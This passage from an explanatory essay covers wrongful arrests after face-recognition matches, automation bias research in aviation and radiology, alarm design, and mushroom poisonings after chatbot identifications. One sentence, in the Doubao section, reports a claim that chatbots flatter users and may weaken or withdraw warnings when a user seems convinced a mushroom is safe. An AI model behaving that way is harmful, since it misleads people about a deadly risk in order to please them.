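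But the rule that a match is not enough leaves a gap even for officers who know it, because it doesn't specify what would be enough. The Jacksonville Beach policy called for "the agency's own identity determination", and an officer could reasonably think looking at the two photographs, or showing them to a witness, would count. Thames Valley Police made much the same defence of Choudhury's arrest.

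Neither step is an independent check. The system has already searched millions of faces for the one most like the probe, so a false match will look like the culprit to a person as well. Experiments on face matching also show that a machine's answer can sway people who compare the photographs afterwards. The problem is worse in a photo line-up, because police choose the other faces, called fillers, for their resemblance to the suspect they already have. In Dillon's case the witness had five fillers to choose from, all picked to look like Dillon. If none of the six was the man she remembered, Dillon was probably the closest. She was "100%" sure. (Biometric Update's *Florida man’s facial recognition match not probable cause for wrongful arrest* gives the police version, in which two witnesses picked him. The same problem would apply to both.)

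Suppose a witness picks the real culprit from a line-up 80% of the time, and an ordinary innocent suspect 10% of the time. An identification then multiplies the odds of guilt by eight. If the innocent suspect is a lookalike the witness would pick 70% of the time, an identification multiplies the odds by only 1.14. The table starts from the odds of 1 to 40 in the earlier search.

| Evidence added to the match | Chance of picking or finding the culprit | Chance for a false match | Probability of guilt |
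|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 2.4% |
| Line-up, if the suspect were no lookalike | 80% | 10% | 17% |
| Line-up with the lookalike | 80% | 70% | 2.8% |
| Phone records placing the suspect near the scene | 90% | 0.1% | 96% |

These percentages are invented, but the last two rows would still differ under most reasonable alternatives. A phone's location doesn't depend on its owner's appearance, so the mistake that produced a false match won't also produce false location evidence. Phone evidence is much weaker when the person lives near the scene and could be there innocently, but it would have been very informative about Lipps, who lived several states away.

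According to the ACLU, in more than half of the 15 known US cases, police showed a line-up to a witness who picked the wrong person. Detroit and Indiana now forbid arrests based only on a match followed by a line-up. This rule is much better than just calling the match a lead, because it excludes a specific kind of confirmation. A stricter rule would require at least one piece of evidence that doesn't depend on appearance, and require officers to tell the judge about the face recognition search and any evidence against the match. Hiding the search can also hurt the prosecution. The ACLU of Ohio describes a Cleveland murder case in which police did not tell a judge that face recognition had led them to a suspect. The trial judge excluded the evidence they found in his house, and prosecutors appealed.

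### The police case

Face recognition may be the only way for a detective with a picture and no name to begin. In the example above, the search reduced 19 million people to about 19. Even if only one in 40 matches is right, the search helps, because a detective can check 19 people's whereabouts in a week or two but could never check 19 million. Biometric Update reports that face recognition had correctly identified Dillon as a suspect in an earlier case.

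British police run about 25,000 searches a month, and only a handful of wrongful arrests are known. This suggests that most searches don't lead to a wrongful arrest, but it doesn't show how many lead to a correct one. The inspectorate found that some of the images police searched with were blurred or showed several faces, so some searches probably had little chance of success. The Home Office is developing a new national system with a better algorithm, which should reduce false matches but can't find a culprit who isn't in the database.

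The strongest figures come from live face recognition, in which cameras compare passers-by with a watchlist of wanted people. London's Metropolitan Police reported 962 arrests in the year to September 2025, and ten false alerts from more than three million faces. If its watchlists held 10,000 people on average, that is about one false alert in three billion comparisons, far below the one in a million assumed earlier. Results elsewhere are more modest. When Wilding and Booth wrote, Thames Valley's cameras had captured around 100,000 faces and led to six arrests.

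Live recognition has advantages over a search from old footage. Police choose where to put the camera, the watchlist is short, and the person is standing in front of an officer who can ask for identification before deciding whether to make an arrest. A false alert may therefore delay an innocent passer-by for a few unpleasant minutes. Lipps, by contrast, was more than a thousand kilometres from the detective who sought her arrest, and according to the police timeline he did not interview her until she had been in jail for five months.

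## Why people accept a wrong identification

Officers arrested Alvi Choudhury even though he looked different from the man in the burglary footage. If the computer match persuaded them, this was automation bias, the tendency to rely on a machine's output instead of looking for evidence and weighing it oneself. It leads to two kinds of error. In an omission error, a person misses something because the system didn't flag it, such as a tumour the software left unmarked. In a commission error, a person follows the system without checking, or against other evidence, as when a forager eats a mushroom labelled "jizong" despite the cup at its foot.

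Neither counts as bias unless contrary evidence was available. Jovchevski, Buijsman and Neerincx (2026), in *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?*, take this to mean information that someone with the right expertise could have recognised as contradictory. Their hardest case is Lavender, an Israeli system that listed potential targets in Gaza. Analysts reportedly often approved its suggestions within seconds. If they had no time to check, Jovchevski and colleagues call the resulting killings wrongful use of the system rather than automation bias. The Wuhan family's accident is hard to classify by the same test. If they could not have recognised a ring or a cup as a sign of an amanita, they trusted a bad tool without ignoring any evidence.

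Automation bias overlaps with complacency, which means monitoring a machine so loosely that one notices fewer of its failures than one would by hand. Some researchers distinguish the two, but *Exploring automation bias in human–AI collaboration* (Romeo and Conti, 2025) uses the terms interchangeably. Anchoring is broader, since the first answer a person hears can pull their later judgement towards it whether it came from a machine or a colleague. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026) describes an experiment in which wrong advice lowered physicians' accuracy about as much when they thought it came from a human expert as when they thought it came from a machine. Some of what looks like automation bias is therefore probably how people respond to advice from any source. In justified deference, by contrast, a person follows a system because it is better at the task and they have no good evidence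 against its answer, though the answer may still be wrong.

### The flight simulator experiments

Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick published the best-known early experiment in 1999. Aviation Today's *Safety in avionics blindly following the computer* (2000) treated it as a warning about modern cockpits, although the 80 participants were students. Skitka writes in *Automation*, a report for NASA, that each student flew eight simulated flights of just over eight minutes, using a joystick to follow a moving target. They also had to press buttons when they passed points on a map or when a gauge entered its red zone.

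Half of the students had an automated aid that announced these events and told them what to do. Out of 100 events, the aid missed six and gave a wrong instruction on another six. The students knew that the aid could fail, and they could have caught every mistake by checking the gauges and map, which they knew were always right.

| Average per student | With the aid | Without the aid |
|---|---|---|
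| Events missed, of the 6 on which the aid was silent | 2.44 | 0.18 |
| Wrong instructions followed, of 6 | 3.92 | – |
| Correct responses to the other 88 events | 83.03 | 71.85 |
| Correct responses to all 100 events | 88.67 | 83.68 |

Only one student followed none of the wrong instructions, and nearly a quarter followed all six. Yet the students with the aid did better overall, gaining about 11.2 correct responses on the events it handled well and losing about 6.2 on the twelve it got wrong. The aid is worth having if all errors are equally harmful, but the students would be better off without it if the errors it causes are more than 1.8 times as harmful as the ones it prevents (11.2 divided by 6.2).

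The students underestimated the aid's reliability, guessing that it announced about 81% of events when it announced 94%. But those who felt that it had taken over responsibility for the gauges and map followed more of its wrong instructions (a correlation of 0.66). They answered the questionnaire after the flights, so the feeling they reported may be partly an excuse for their mistakes.

Professional pilots made similar mistakes. Jovchevski and colleagues describe a 1992 simulation of an engine fire in which an automated checklist instructed pilots to shut down the engine that wasn't burning. Three quarters of the pilots using it did so, compared with a quarter of those using a traditional checklist.

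Skitka then tested whether a second person would help, with 144 students flying alone or in pairs. Pairs made as many omission and commission errors as single students, though the co-pilots also had multiplication problems to work through. This is worrying for hospitals and police forces that rely on a second person to catch the machine's mistakes, at least if that person can also see the machine's answer and has other work to do. Teaching students about automation bias reduced commission errors from 3.84 to 2.59 out of six but had no effect on omission errors.

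### Where the attention goes

*Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (Parasuraman and Manzey, 2010) reviewed the experiments and proposed that attention explains much of both complacency and automation bias. Someone with several tasks gives less attention to the one a machine is handling. Usually nothing goes wrong, so the habit grows, and the person isn't looking when the machine fails. On this account, a more reliable machine can make its user worse at catching errors, because fewer failures remind the user to check.

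This fits omission errors well. Commission errors are harder to explain, because the machine's instruction is a reminder to look at the gauge. People may skip the gauge, look at it without taking in what it shows, or understand it and believe the machine instead. Parasuraman and Manzey acknowledged that little evidence distinguished these possibilities.

Parasuraman and Manzey's 2010 review found complacency in experts as well as novices, and simple practice did not remove it. Automation bias also affected both groups, and the review concluded that training and instructions could not prevent it. Training can still reduce it. Skitka's lesson on automation bias cut commission errors by a third, but the students who received it still followed more than two in every six wrong instructions.

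Parasuraman and Manzey found more bias when an aid recommended a specific action than when it only helped with the analysis. A mushroom app that displays "non-toxic" comes close to recommending that the user eat the mushroom, whereas one that lists likely species and their distinguishing features lets the user compare those features with the mushroom.

Divided attention can't be the whole explanation, because automation bias also occurs when people have only one task. Romeo and Conti cite an earlier review that linked the bias to how hard the machine's answer is to verify. Alberdi and colleagues (2009) object to calling omission errors "over-reliance", because the word suggests a single cause and encourages remedies, such as training, that address only some of the causes. A radiologist might search a scan less carefully because the software hadn't marked anything, or might notice a faint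 shadow and dismiss it because the software hadn't marked it. Training in how to search would help only with the first problem.

### Radiologists who see the wrong answer

Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Automation Bias in Mammography*, asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, a standard scale of how suspicious a breast image looks. The radiologists believed an AI system was suggesting the ratings, but the system was simulated. The first ten suggestions were correct, which gave the radiologists a reason to trust the system. Twelve of the next 40 were wrong.

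| Share of mammograms rated correctly | Inexperienced | Moderately experienced | Very experienced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suggestion correct | 79.7% | 81.3% | 82.3% |
| Suggestion wrong | 19.8% | 24.8% | 45.5% |

The three experience groups were almost equally accurate when the suggestions were correct, but when the suggestions were wrong, even the very experienced readers got more than half of the mammograms wrong. Inexperienced readers were the most likely to accept a rating that was too high, which in a clinic can lead to an unnecessary biopsy.

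Sánchez points out that no patient depended on these ratings and that a 30% error rate is far higher than that of systems in clinical use. It is unclear which way the error rate would distort the result. Readers have many chances to become suspicious of a system that is wrong so often, so they might follow a rare mistake by a good system even more readily.

The table also lacks a row for mammograms read without any suggestion, so it doesn't show how many of the errors the readers would have made anyway. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* includes such a comparison. When doctors saw a wrong diagnosis from the AI, their own first diagnosis matched it in 29 of 51 consultations (57%). When the AI's wrong diagnosis was hidden from them, their first diagnosis still matched it in 19 of 47 (40%). The doctors would therefore have made most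 of these errors without seeing the AI's diagnosis, and the remaining difference could be due to chance.

In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms*, Kim, Schramm and colleagues (2025) had nine radiologists look for aneurysms, which are bulges in an artery that can burst and kill, in 20 brain scans. The radiologists read each scan once with a commercial AI product and once without it, at least four weeks apart. In half of the scans, the AI had flagged at least one healthy vessel.

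Without the AI, the three inexperienced readers were certain that there was no aneurysm at the spots it had falsely flagged in 19 of 30 readings. With the AI, they were certain in only 7. The very experienced readers were certain in 19 of 30 with and without it. But the inexperienced readers also found every aneurysm with the AI, compared with 69% on their own. That is about 11 more aneurysms found, and 12 more recommendations of a follow-up scan for a healthy vessel.

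Accepting more follow-up scans in order to miss fewer aneurysms is a very good trade if a missed aneurysm can kill and a follow-up scan takes an afternoon. It would be less good in ordinary practice, because only about 2% of people have an aneurysm and false alarms would make up a much larger share of what the AI flagged. Two of the radiologists said that for legal reasons they would feel obliged to follow up a flagged spot even if they doubted it was an aneurysm. Their judgement is intact but they are afraid to act on it, which looks like automation bias from outside.

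Many of Kim's readers assumed that the software missed very little and worried only about its false alarms. An eye-tracking study described by Sánchez suggests that this is a mistake. Ten British breast-screening readers examined 60 cases with and without AI marks. On the cancers that the AI missed, their median sensitivity fell from 71% without the marks to 39% with them. The study was small and deliberately included many AI errors. Still, misses are more dangerous than false alarms, because a reader who overlooks a cancer sends the woman home, while a false alarm leads to another test.

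In real screening, AI support has so far helped radiologists find more cancers overall, though they may well have missed some because the AI did not mark them. Sánchez reports the results of MASAI, a Swedish trial with almost 106,000 women. Radiologists with AI support found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 under standard reading by two radiologists. Cancers that surfaced between screening rounds, where any extra misses should show up, were no more common with AI (1.55 per 1,000 against 1.76).

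Evidence is mixed on whether experience protects people from accepting a wrong identification. Dusunceli Atman, Bozer Uludag and colleagues (2026), in *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, gave 20 radiology residents written breast-imaging reports with an AI's estimate of the cancer risk. When the estimate was badly wrong, early-stage residents' correct management decisions fell from 77.3% to 45.3%, while advanced residents' barely changed (90.7% to 89.3%). The cases were fictional and contained no images, so they tested judgement more than perception. In a 1998 study cited by Jovchevski and colleagues, however, experienced pilots made more omission errors than inexperienced ones.

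One explanation would reconcile these results, though nobody seems to have tested it directly. Expertise gives people better evidence of their own, which helps them reject a wrong answer if they check it. But experts can stop checking when a system is usually right, as pilots can after years of uneventful flights with a reliable autopilot.

### Whether long use erodes unaided skill

A person who must catch a system's mistakes needs to be able to do the task without it. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) examines whether this ability declines after doctors start using AI. Colonoscopists look for adenomas, growths in the bowel that can turn into cancer, and their adenoma detection rate is the share of examinations in which they find at least one. Four Polish centres introduced AI detection in late 2021,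 and the researchers compared this rate in examinations done without AI in the three months before and the three months after.

| Examinations without AI | Number | With an adenoma found | Detection rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the centres introduced AI | 795 | 226 | 28.4% |
| After the centres introduced AI | 648 | 145 | 22.4% |

The drop of six percentage points means the doctors found adenomas in one fewer patient in every 17 examinations. The confidence interval runs from 1.6 to 10.5 points, or from one patient in about 60 to one in about ten. All 19 doctors were experienced.

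The two periods involved different patients, and the doctors' other circumstances may also have changed. Age matters, for example, because the odds of finding an adenoma were 3.6 times as high in patients aged 60 or over, according to HMP Global Learning Network's *AI exposure may reduce polyp detection skills endoscopists*. The analysis still found a decline after adjusting for age and sex, but it could not rule out every other difference. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI quoted in Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025), warned against concluding that AI alone was responsible.

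Even if AI did cause the drop, doctors may not have lost any skill. They may have searched less carefully because they were used to the system alerting them, and that habit might disappear within weeks of switching it off. Three months of data aren't enough to tell which happened. Sánchez's search found no other study that measured this directly in clinicians. There is some contrary evidence. *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, an editorial about a study by Okumura and colleagues, calls that study's results on AI-assisted colonoscopy reassuring. For now, the Polish result justifies continuing to measure how well doctors perform without AI, but not taking it away from them.

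### Rejecting a machine that is right

People also reject machine advice they should have taken. Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey named this "algorithm aversion" in 2015. In their experiments, people chose between a statistical model's forecasts and a human's. Those who had seen the model make forecasts, some of them wrong, were less willing to choose it, even when they had seen it outperform the human.

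Aversion to a recognition system can also do irreversible harm, for example if a dermatologist dismisses a correct warning of melanoma. *Clinicians' Trust in AI-Based Clinical Recommendations Across Controlled Primary Care–Style Clinical Vignettes* (2026) contrasts its findings with an earlier study by Küper and colleagues, in which 223 dermatologists classifying images relied little on the AI and a lot on themselves. In the newer study, a group made up mostly of nurses accepted half of the AI's wrong recommendations on short primary-care cases, although on average they trusted the wrong ones less than the right ones. These findings, like those of Campagner and colleagues' study of clinicians, don't support the assumption that medical staff generally believe the machine.

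Whether people trust an automated identification too much or too little seems to depend a good deal on what they have seen. Guards who deal with false gun alarms all day see the detector fail constantly, so they start to ignore it. A forager whose first 30 mushrooms happened to be edible has seen only successes. Amatoxins also take hours to cause symptoms, so the first failure the forager notices may be a poisoning. Distrust learned from past failures can't protect people from errors they never see, which include most rare, irreversible ones.

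Skill and confidence also matter. In the study by Dusunceli Atman and colleagues, the advanced residents gave wrong risk estimates a median confidence rating of 1 out of 5, while the beginners gave them 3. Romeo and Conti report that people who are confident in their own decision generally rely less on a machine, but they also describe evidence that confident people over-rely on a system that agrees with them. The Wuhan family, who already believed they had picked jizong, would fit that pattern.

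Institutions can push people towards or away from relying on an automated identification. Jovchevski and colleagues cite a survey in which many Canadian judges and lawyers did not consider risk-assessment software particularly reliable but preferred to use it because it reduced their own professional risk. Better-calibrated trust would not change such behaviour. *Developing, Purchasing, Implementing and Monitoring AI Tools in Radiology*, a joint statement by five radiology societies, warns of both automation bias and algorithm aversion. General advice to "trust AI less" is therefore risky, since it would also reach people who already trust it too little.

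### What is wrong with automation bias?

Some researchers attribute automation bias to mental shortcuts. They see people as "cognitive misers" who avoid effort when they can, and who accept the machine's answer because it saves them from looking for evidence. On this view, accepting a wrong answer is a kind of carelessness. Skitka and her colleagues favoured this account, and in another study they found that people made fewer errors of both omission and commission when they had to answer for their accuracy. Other researchers blame excessive trust, arguing that a person may look at all the evidence and still give the machine more authority than it deserves.

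These explanations probably apply to different situations. According to Jovchevski and colleagues, Skitka's group found that belief in the superiority of computers strongly predicted obedience when the contrary evidence was easy to see. When the evidence took effort to find, vigilance mattered more. Jovchevski and colleagues therefore distinguish weak automation bias, in which a person never checks, from strong automation bias, in which a person knows of the contrary evidence and follows the machine anyway. They regard the weak kind as negligence. Most of their argument concerns the strong kind, which they consider wrong for a further reason:

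1. When a decision could kill or gravely harm someone, a human must exercise moral judgement over it, out of respect for the people affected.
2. To do so, the human must be able to justify the decision with reasons that concern the particular case.
3. Someone who defers despite contrary evidence can offer only a reason about the system, namely that it is usually right.
4. That person has therefore failed in their duty, even though a human formally made the decision.

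In an example from Jovchevski and colleagues, software classifies a lump in a patient's lung as benign. The radiologist sees that the lump has spiky edges and knows that the patient has smoked heavily, both well-known warning signs. The radiologist thinks it is probably not benign, but discharges the patient, assuming the software must know better. Jovchevski and colleagues argue that this also undermines the radiologist's autonomy, since the radiologist acts against their own judgement. They consider an error of this kind morally more troubling than the same error by a fully autonomous machine, because the human was there to prevent it.

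The best objection is that the radiologist may owe it to the patient to defer to the software. If the software is right more often than the radiologist when the two disagree, following it saves more lives, and the patient presumably cares more about surviving than about who made the call. In the earlier example of 100 mushrooms, a forager who always deferred to the app would go against their own opinion 23 times and be right to do so 19 times.

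In an experiment that Jovchevski and colleagues use as evidence, Rosbach and colleagues asked 28 pathology experts to estimate the share of tumour cells in tissue images. In 67 of 560 estimates made with AI help, the experts replaced their own assessment with the AI's. This made 29 estimates better and 38 worse. Only the 38 count as automation bias, although the experts did the same thing in all 67 and could not have known which would turn out well. With numbers this small, the split could easily be chance.

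Jovchevski and colleagues reply that people trust a system too much when they trust it beyond what it can do, however unsure they are of their own judgment. They describe a loan officer who thinks, without much confidence, that an applicant with an irregular income is probably creditworthy. The officer knows that the AI was trained on too few such applicants but defers to it anyway. That does seem biased, but the officer had a specific reason to distrust the system in this case, and nothing suggests that the pathologists had one.

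Whether deference is reasonable depends on how strong the contrary evidence is. Suppose an app is right 95% of the time when it names a mushroom "jizong", and every mistake is a deadly amanita. The odds that the name is right are 19 to 1. If a forager feels uneasy, and such unease is twice as common with amanitas as with jizong, the odds fall to 19 to 2. The name is still about 90% likely to be right, though nobody should eat the mushroom at those odds. If the forager instead finds a cup at the base of the stem, which is 900 times as common with amanitas, the odds become 19 to 900, or about a 2% chance that the name is right. Anyone who still believes the app because it is usually right is misreading the evidence, since that 95% came almost entirely from mushrooms without a cup.

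Jovchevski and colleagues accept that deference can be rational when a system clearly outperforms people at a task they can't check, and that a person may follow the machine after reflecting on the case. Their view therefore permits almost all the deference that a sensible defender would want. The remaining dispute is about a radiologist who has looked carefully and disagrees with the software, and whose only reason to defer is its better record on lumps like this one. Jovchevski and colleagues would find that reason insufficient. But if the record is good and covers lumps with spiky edges in heavy smokers, it is a reason about this patient, and probably a better one than the radiologist's own impression.

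## What warnings achieve and why they fail

If people accept wrong identifications because they have stopped looking for themselves, a warning might make them look again. Warnings include alarms, which signal a danger in the world, such as a gun in a camera image, and disclaimers, which signal a danger in relying on the system, such as a note under a mushroom's name that a photograph can't rule out poison. Researchers have studied alarms for decades, but disclaimers on recognition systems are newer, and lessons from alarms don't always apply to them.

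### Acting on an alarm and relaxing in its silence

*Conceptual issues in the study of dynamic hazard warnings* (Meyer, 2004) distinguishes two responses to an alarm system. Compliance means acting when the alarm sounds, and reliance, in a narrower sense than usual, means relaxing when it is silent. In Meyer's example, a cockpit alarm warns of ice in the carburettor, which can stop the engine. The pilot complies by dealing with the ice, and relies on the alarm by not looking for ice while it is silent. The Wuhan family also relied on the absence of a warning, if 人民日报健康客户端 is right that they ate because the AI had shown no sign of poison.

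Suppose ice forms on 20 of 1,000 flights, and the designer can choose between two thresholds for the alarm.

| | Strict alarm | Sensitive alarm |
|---|---|---|
| Icy flights detected, of 20 | 15 | 19 |
| False alarms on the 980 other flights | 10 | 98 |
| Share of alarms that are real | 60% | 16% |
| Chance of ice when the alarm is silent | 0.5% | 0.1% |

In theory, the sensitive alarm's false alarms should reduce compliance, because people have less reason to believe it when it sounds. The strict alarm's misses should reduce reliance, because its silence is less reassuring.

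But a pilot shouldn't necessarily comply less just because most alarms are false. If flying on with ice is 100 times as bad as heating the carburettor needlessly, the pilot should turn on the heat whenever the chance of ice is above about 1%. The chance of ice is well above that when either alarm sounds. Without an alarm installed, the chance of ice is 2%, so the pilot should use the heat on every flight. The alarm is useful because the pilot can safely leave the heat off when it is silent.

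If pilots obey every alarm, the sensitive alarm is better than the strict one. It leads to 98 needless heatings and one miss, which counts as 100 needless heatings, for a total of 198. The total is 510 for the strict alarm and 980 for heating on every flight. But if pilots ignore the sensitive alarm half the time, at random, its total rises to about 1,100, and they would do better to have no alarm and always use the heat.

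Experiments support the distinction between compliance and reliance, but the two effects overlap. *On the Independence of Compliance and Reliance* (Dixon, Wickens and McCarley, 2007) tested 32 students on a tracking task and a monitoring task, with an automated aid for the monitoring. An aid prone to misses seemed to reduce only reliance, whereas one prone to false alarms reduced both reliance and compliance and harmed overall performance more. This is probably because false alarms interrupt people and are easy to recognise as mistakes, which makes people doubt the system even when it is silent.

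Wickens and Colcombe (2007) reached a different conclusion about which error is worse in *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting Associated With a Cockpit Display of Traffic Information*. Their student pilots also complied less as false alerts became more common, but did better at the flying task. Wickens and Colcombe concluded that some extra false alerts were justified because misses had serious consequences. Designers therefore can't assume that either error is always worse for users' attention, and have to test the alarm alongside users' other work.

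### Crying wolf

The cry-wolf effect is the tendency to ignore alarms, or respond to them late, after many false ones. *Human Probability Matching Behaviour in Response to Alarms of Varying Reliability* (Bliss, Gilson and Deaton, 1995) tested it on students doing a demanding task, with alarms that were real 25%, 50% or 75% of the time. About nine in ten students roughly matched their response rate to the alarms' reliability, so they answered about a quarter of the alarms when a quarter were real.

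Matching the response rate to the share of alarms that are real can be a terrible policy, even though it feels reasonable. If 25 of 100 alarms are real, someone who answers 25 at random will miss about 19 real ones. If a miss is 100 times as bad as a needless response, the total harm equals that of about 1,900 needless responses, compared with 75 for answering every alarm. People can do better than random if they have other clues about which alarms are real, and checking an alarm is often easier than acting on it.

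Those clues may explain why the effect doesn't always appear at work. *False Alerts in Air Traffic Control Conflict Alerting System* (Wickens, Rice and colleagues, 2009) analysed 495 alerts about aircraft that might come too close to each other, nearly half of which were false. Centres with more false alerts had more alerts that got no response, but there was no evidence that controllers ignored true alerts or responded more slowly. They often redirected the aircraft before the alert sounded, because they were already watching the traffic. A guard who can glance at the camera image can also check an alarm independently, at least until there are too many alarms to check each one. A forager who doesn't know what a deadly amanita looks like can't check an identification by looking at the mushroom.

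A likelihood alarm tries to reduce the problem by showing how probable the danger is. In the carburettor example, the designer could use both thresholds. The 25 alarms that pass the strict one would read "ice likely", and 15 of them would be real. The other 92 would read "ice possible", and four would be real. A busy pilot could then respond to the first kind immediately and to the second after checking the instruments. But pilots might treat "possible" as permission to do nothing, although a 4% chance of ice is still four times the level at which they should act.

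Sorkin, Kantowitz and Kantowitz (1988) introduced graded alarms in *Likelihood Alarm Displays*. Their participants did a tracking task while monitoring a set of numbers, and a colour or a synthetic voice indicated how likely the numbers were to contain a signal. The alarms helped participants divide their attention between the tasks without necessarily adding to their workload.

Later results conflict. Wickens and Colcombe found no benefit from three alert levels over two. *Supporting Attention Allocation in Multitask Environments* (Wiczorek and Manzey, 2014) found that graded likelihood alarms increased trust, compliance and performance on both tasks compared with simple on-off alarms. People did best when they could also check the raw data. Graded alarms therefore seem worth trying where users have several things to watch and a quick way to check. None of these laboratory tests involved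 real harm, so they don't show how people would treat a "possible" alarm about something deadly.

### What Doubao told its user

The case of the poisoned Doubao user became public in June 2026. 新京报's *抖音副总裁李亮回应“豆包误判蘑菇致用户中毒”* (2026) reports a statement by Li Liang, a vice-president of Douyin Group, which runs the chatbot. The user had photographed mushrooms picked in a housing compound, and Doubao identified them as 鸡腿菇, the edible shaggy ink cap. According to Li, the same reply warned that this species is very easily confused with the highly poisonous green-spored parasol, which causes severe gastroenteritis. It also strongly advised against eating the mushrooms if they were wild, and said that a picture alone can't completely rule out a poisonous lookalike.

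This is the company's version, and the report doesn't quote the user. Li's statement also doesn't mention the kidney failure in OECD's database entry. The entry's summary is AI-generated, so that detail is less certain than the poisoning itself. 科技日报's *“经AI认证为无毒”，一人吃完野蘑菇进了ICU* (2026) describes a different patient, a man from Zhuji in eastern China, who did develop acute kidney failure and muscle breakdown after an AI called his mushrooms non-toxic. He recovered in intensive care. The AI had falsely reassured him, whereas the Doubao user apparently got good advice and didn't follow it.

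The wording may have been part of the problem, because Doubao's strongest advice applied only "if" the mushrooms came from the wild, and the user had found them in a residential compound. A resident could easily have thought that a warning about wild mushrooms didn't cover the lawn outside. But 羊城晚报's *60岁阿姨公园采摘野生蘑菇煮汤，狗吃了没事人却险进ICU* (2026) reports that the green-spored parasol grows in parks, on the lawns of housing compounds and along roadsides, and causes more poisonings in Wuhan in summer than any other mushroom. A 60-year-old woman there picked a dozen or so in a small city park and ended up in hospital.

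In his statement, Li also advised against eating anything picked in a housing compound, because even a harmless species may carry pesticide. That advice would have applied to the user, but the parts of Doubao's reply that Li quoted don't include it.

### Informing the user or shifting the blame

A disclaimer that accompanies every answer can't help a user tell a poisonous mushroom from an edible one. Suppose the odds that a mushroom is poisonous are 1 to 9. If the app shows "do not eat" for every mushroom, the odds stay at 1 to 9. If it showed the warning for 90% of poisonous mushrooms and only 10% of edible ones, the warning would multiply the odds by nine, and a mushroom with the warning would be as likely to be poisonous as edible.

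Many disclaimers are the same for every query. When 科技日报's reporters asked several chatbots in August, all replied that they couldn't reliably recognise poisonous mushrooms. That is useful to someone who thinks AI can identify anything, but they only need to learn it once. Doubao's remark about the green-spored parasol worked partly as an alarm, because it named a danger in the mushroom the user was holding.

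Someone who photographs a mushroom before cooking it wants to know whether it is edible. When the reply names a popular edible species, the name seems to answer that question, and the accompanying warning looks like a formality. 快科技's *AI时代的红利？多人被AI误导食用毒蘑菇进了ICU* (2026) adds that chatbots tend to please their users and may play down or even withdraw a warning when the user seems convinced that a mushroom is safe, but it gives no test results for this. If this is true, chatbots are most likely to weaken or withdraw the warning for the users who are most likely to eat the mushroom.

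Two commentaries on the Doubao case emphasise different causes. *AI辨菇，当心一键中毒* (董碧辉, 2026) says that people who let an AI's answer decide whether they eat a mushroom are gambling with their lives. *警惕“AI依赖症”* (徐建辉, 2026) also wants users to make the decision themselves, but suspects that advertising words such as "smart" and "precise" have taught them to trust AI too much. If so, companies are using disclaimers to correct an impression that their own marketing created.

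The warning was useful to Douyin, whose vice-president quoted it when the poisoning became news. But it was also correct, and anyone who obeyed it would have been safe. One poisoning can't show that the warning usually fails, because people who read it and threw their mushrooms away don't make the news. Douyin could find out how often it fails by asking a sample of users what they did with the mushrooms they photographed. Without such figures, a company can fairly claim that it warned users, but not that the warning protected them.

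### Three experiments on warning people about AI

Vicente and Matute (2026), in *Warning people about the risk of AI error*, measured what people do after such a warning. Participants played doctors diagnosing a fictional disease from pictures of dark and light cells. They only had to judge which colour was more common, and could do this almost perfectly unaided. In the first phase, they saw 60 pictures, each with a recommendation from a simulated AI. The AI was wrong on ten, all with the same 60:40 mix of colours. In the second phase, they classified 25 pictures without the AI.

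The first experiment involved 175 university students. Before starting, one group read that 20% of the AI's recommendations were wrong, another read that 80% were correct, and a third read nothing about accuracy. The second experiment, with 198 people recruited online, used a general warning that AI systems are "not infallible" and can be biased. The third, with 243 people, repeated the second and added a group who read the warning but worked without the AI. The table shows how often people misclassified the kind of picture that the AI got wrong.

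| | With the AI on | With the AI off |
|---|---|---|
| Experiment 1: "20% wrong" | 13% | 7% |
| Experiment 1: "80% correct" | 20% | 13% |
| Experiment 1: no accuracy figure | 29% | 19% |
| Experiment 2: general warning | 17% | 14% |
| Experiment 2: no warning | 30% | 28% |
| Experiment 3: general warning | 32% | 15% |
| Experiment 3: no warning | 35% | 24% |
| Experiment 3: warning, never any AI | 4% | 6% |

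Vicente and Matute recommend telling users the error rate instead of the accuracy, but their first experiment supports this only weakly. The difference between the "20% wrong" and "80% correct" groups was not statistically significant. Students who read "20% wrong" did make significantly fewer errors than those who read nothing, but only in the second half of the AI phase, and no other difference between groups was significant. Among the earlier studies they cite, Lacson and colleagues found that such framing changed how people used an automated aid, but Kim and Song found that either version lowered acceptance of the AI's advice, with no difference between the two.

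The general warning clearly reduced errors in the second experiment, but in the third, the warned and unwarned groups did not differ significantly, whether the AI was on or off. Across the two experiments combined, the warning cut errors from about 32% to 24% with the AI on (a reduction of 8 percentage points, give or take roughly 7) and from about 26% to 14% with it off (12 points, give or take roughly 6). The warning therefore probably helps, but most errors remained. In the third experiment, warned people made eight times as many errors with the AI on as with it off.

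Some of the AI's influence also persisted after the AI was removed. In the third experiment, unwarned people still misclassified 24% of the relevant pictures, compared with 6% among those who had never used the AI. Vicente and Matute conclude that the warning protected people at this stage, because the warned group's 15% did not differ significantly from 6%. This is weak evidence by itself, since 15% did not differ significantly from 24% either, but the combined figures support the conclusion better.

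The second phase also included pictures with equal numbers of dark and light cells, which have no right answer. In the third experiment, people who had used the AI leaned more towards its error on these pictures than people who hadn't. In the first two experiments, warnings did not significantly change this tendency.

In the first experiment, the students who were told nothing about the AI's accuracy copied its mistakes most often, even though they estimated its error rate at 22%, closer to the true 17% than the other two groups' estimates. A belief that the AI was perfect therefore does not explain why people followed it. A warning probably helps by prompting people to look at the picture, which in this task was enough to find the right answer.

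Vicente and Matute also tested whether results differed when the AI tended to miss the disease rather than diagnose it in healthy patients. They found no significant effect, perhaps because the participants weren't doctors and no patient could be harmed. The warnings did not make people do noticeably worse on pictures that the AI classified correctly, but this may not hold for harder tasks. Distrusting the AI does no harm when people can see the answer for themselves, but it could make them reject good advice on a task they can't do alone. Vicente and Matute cite a study by Gaba and colleagues in which a warning about bias made people less likely to trust a fair model.

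### What makes a warning change behaviour

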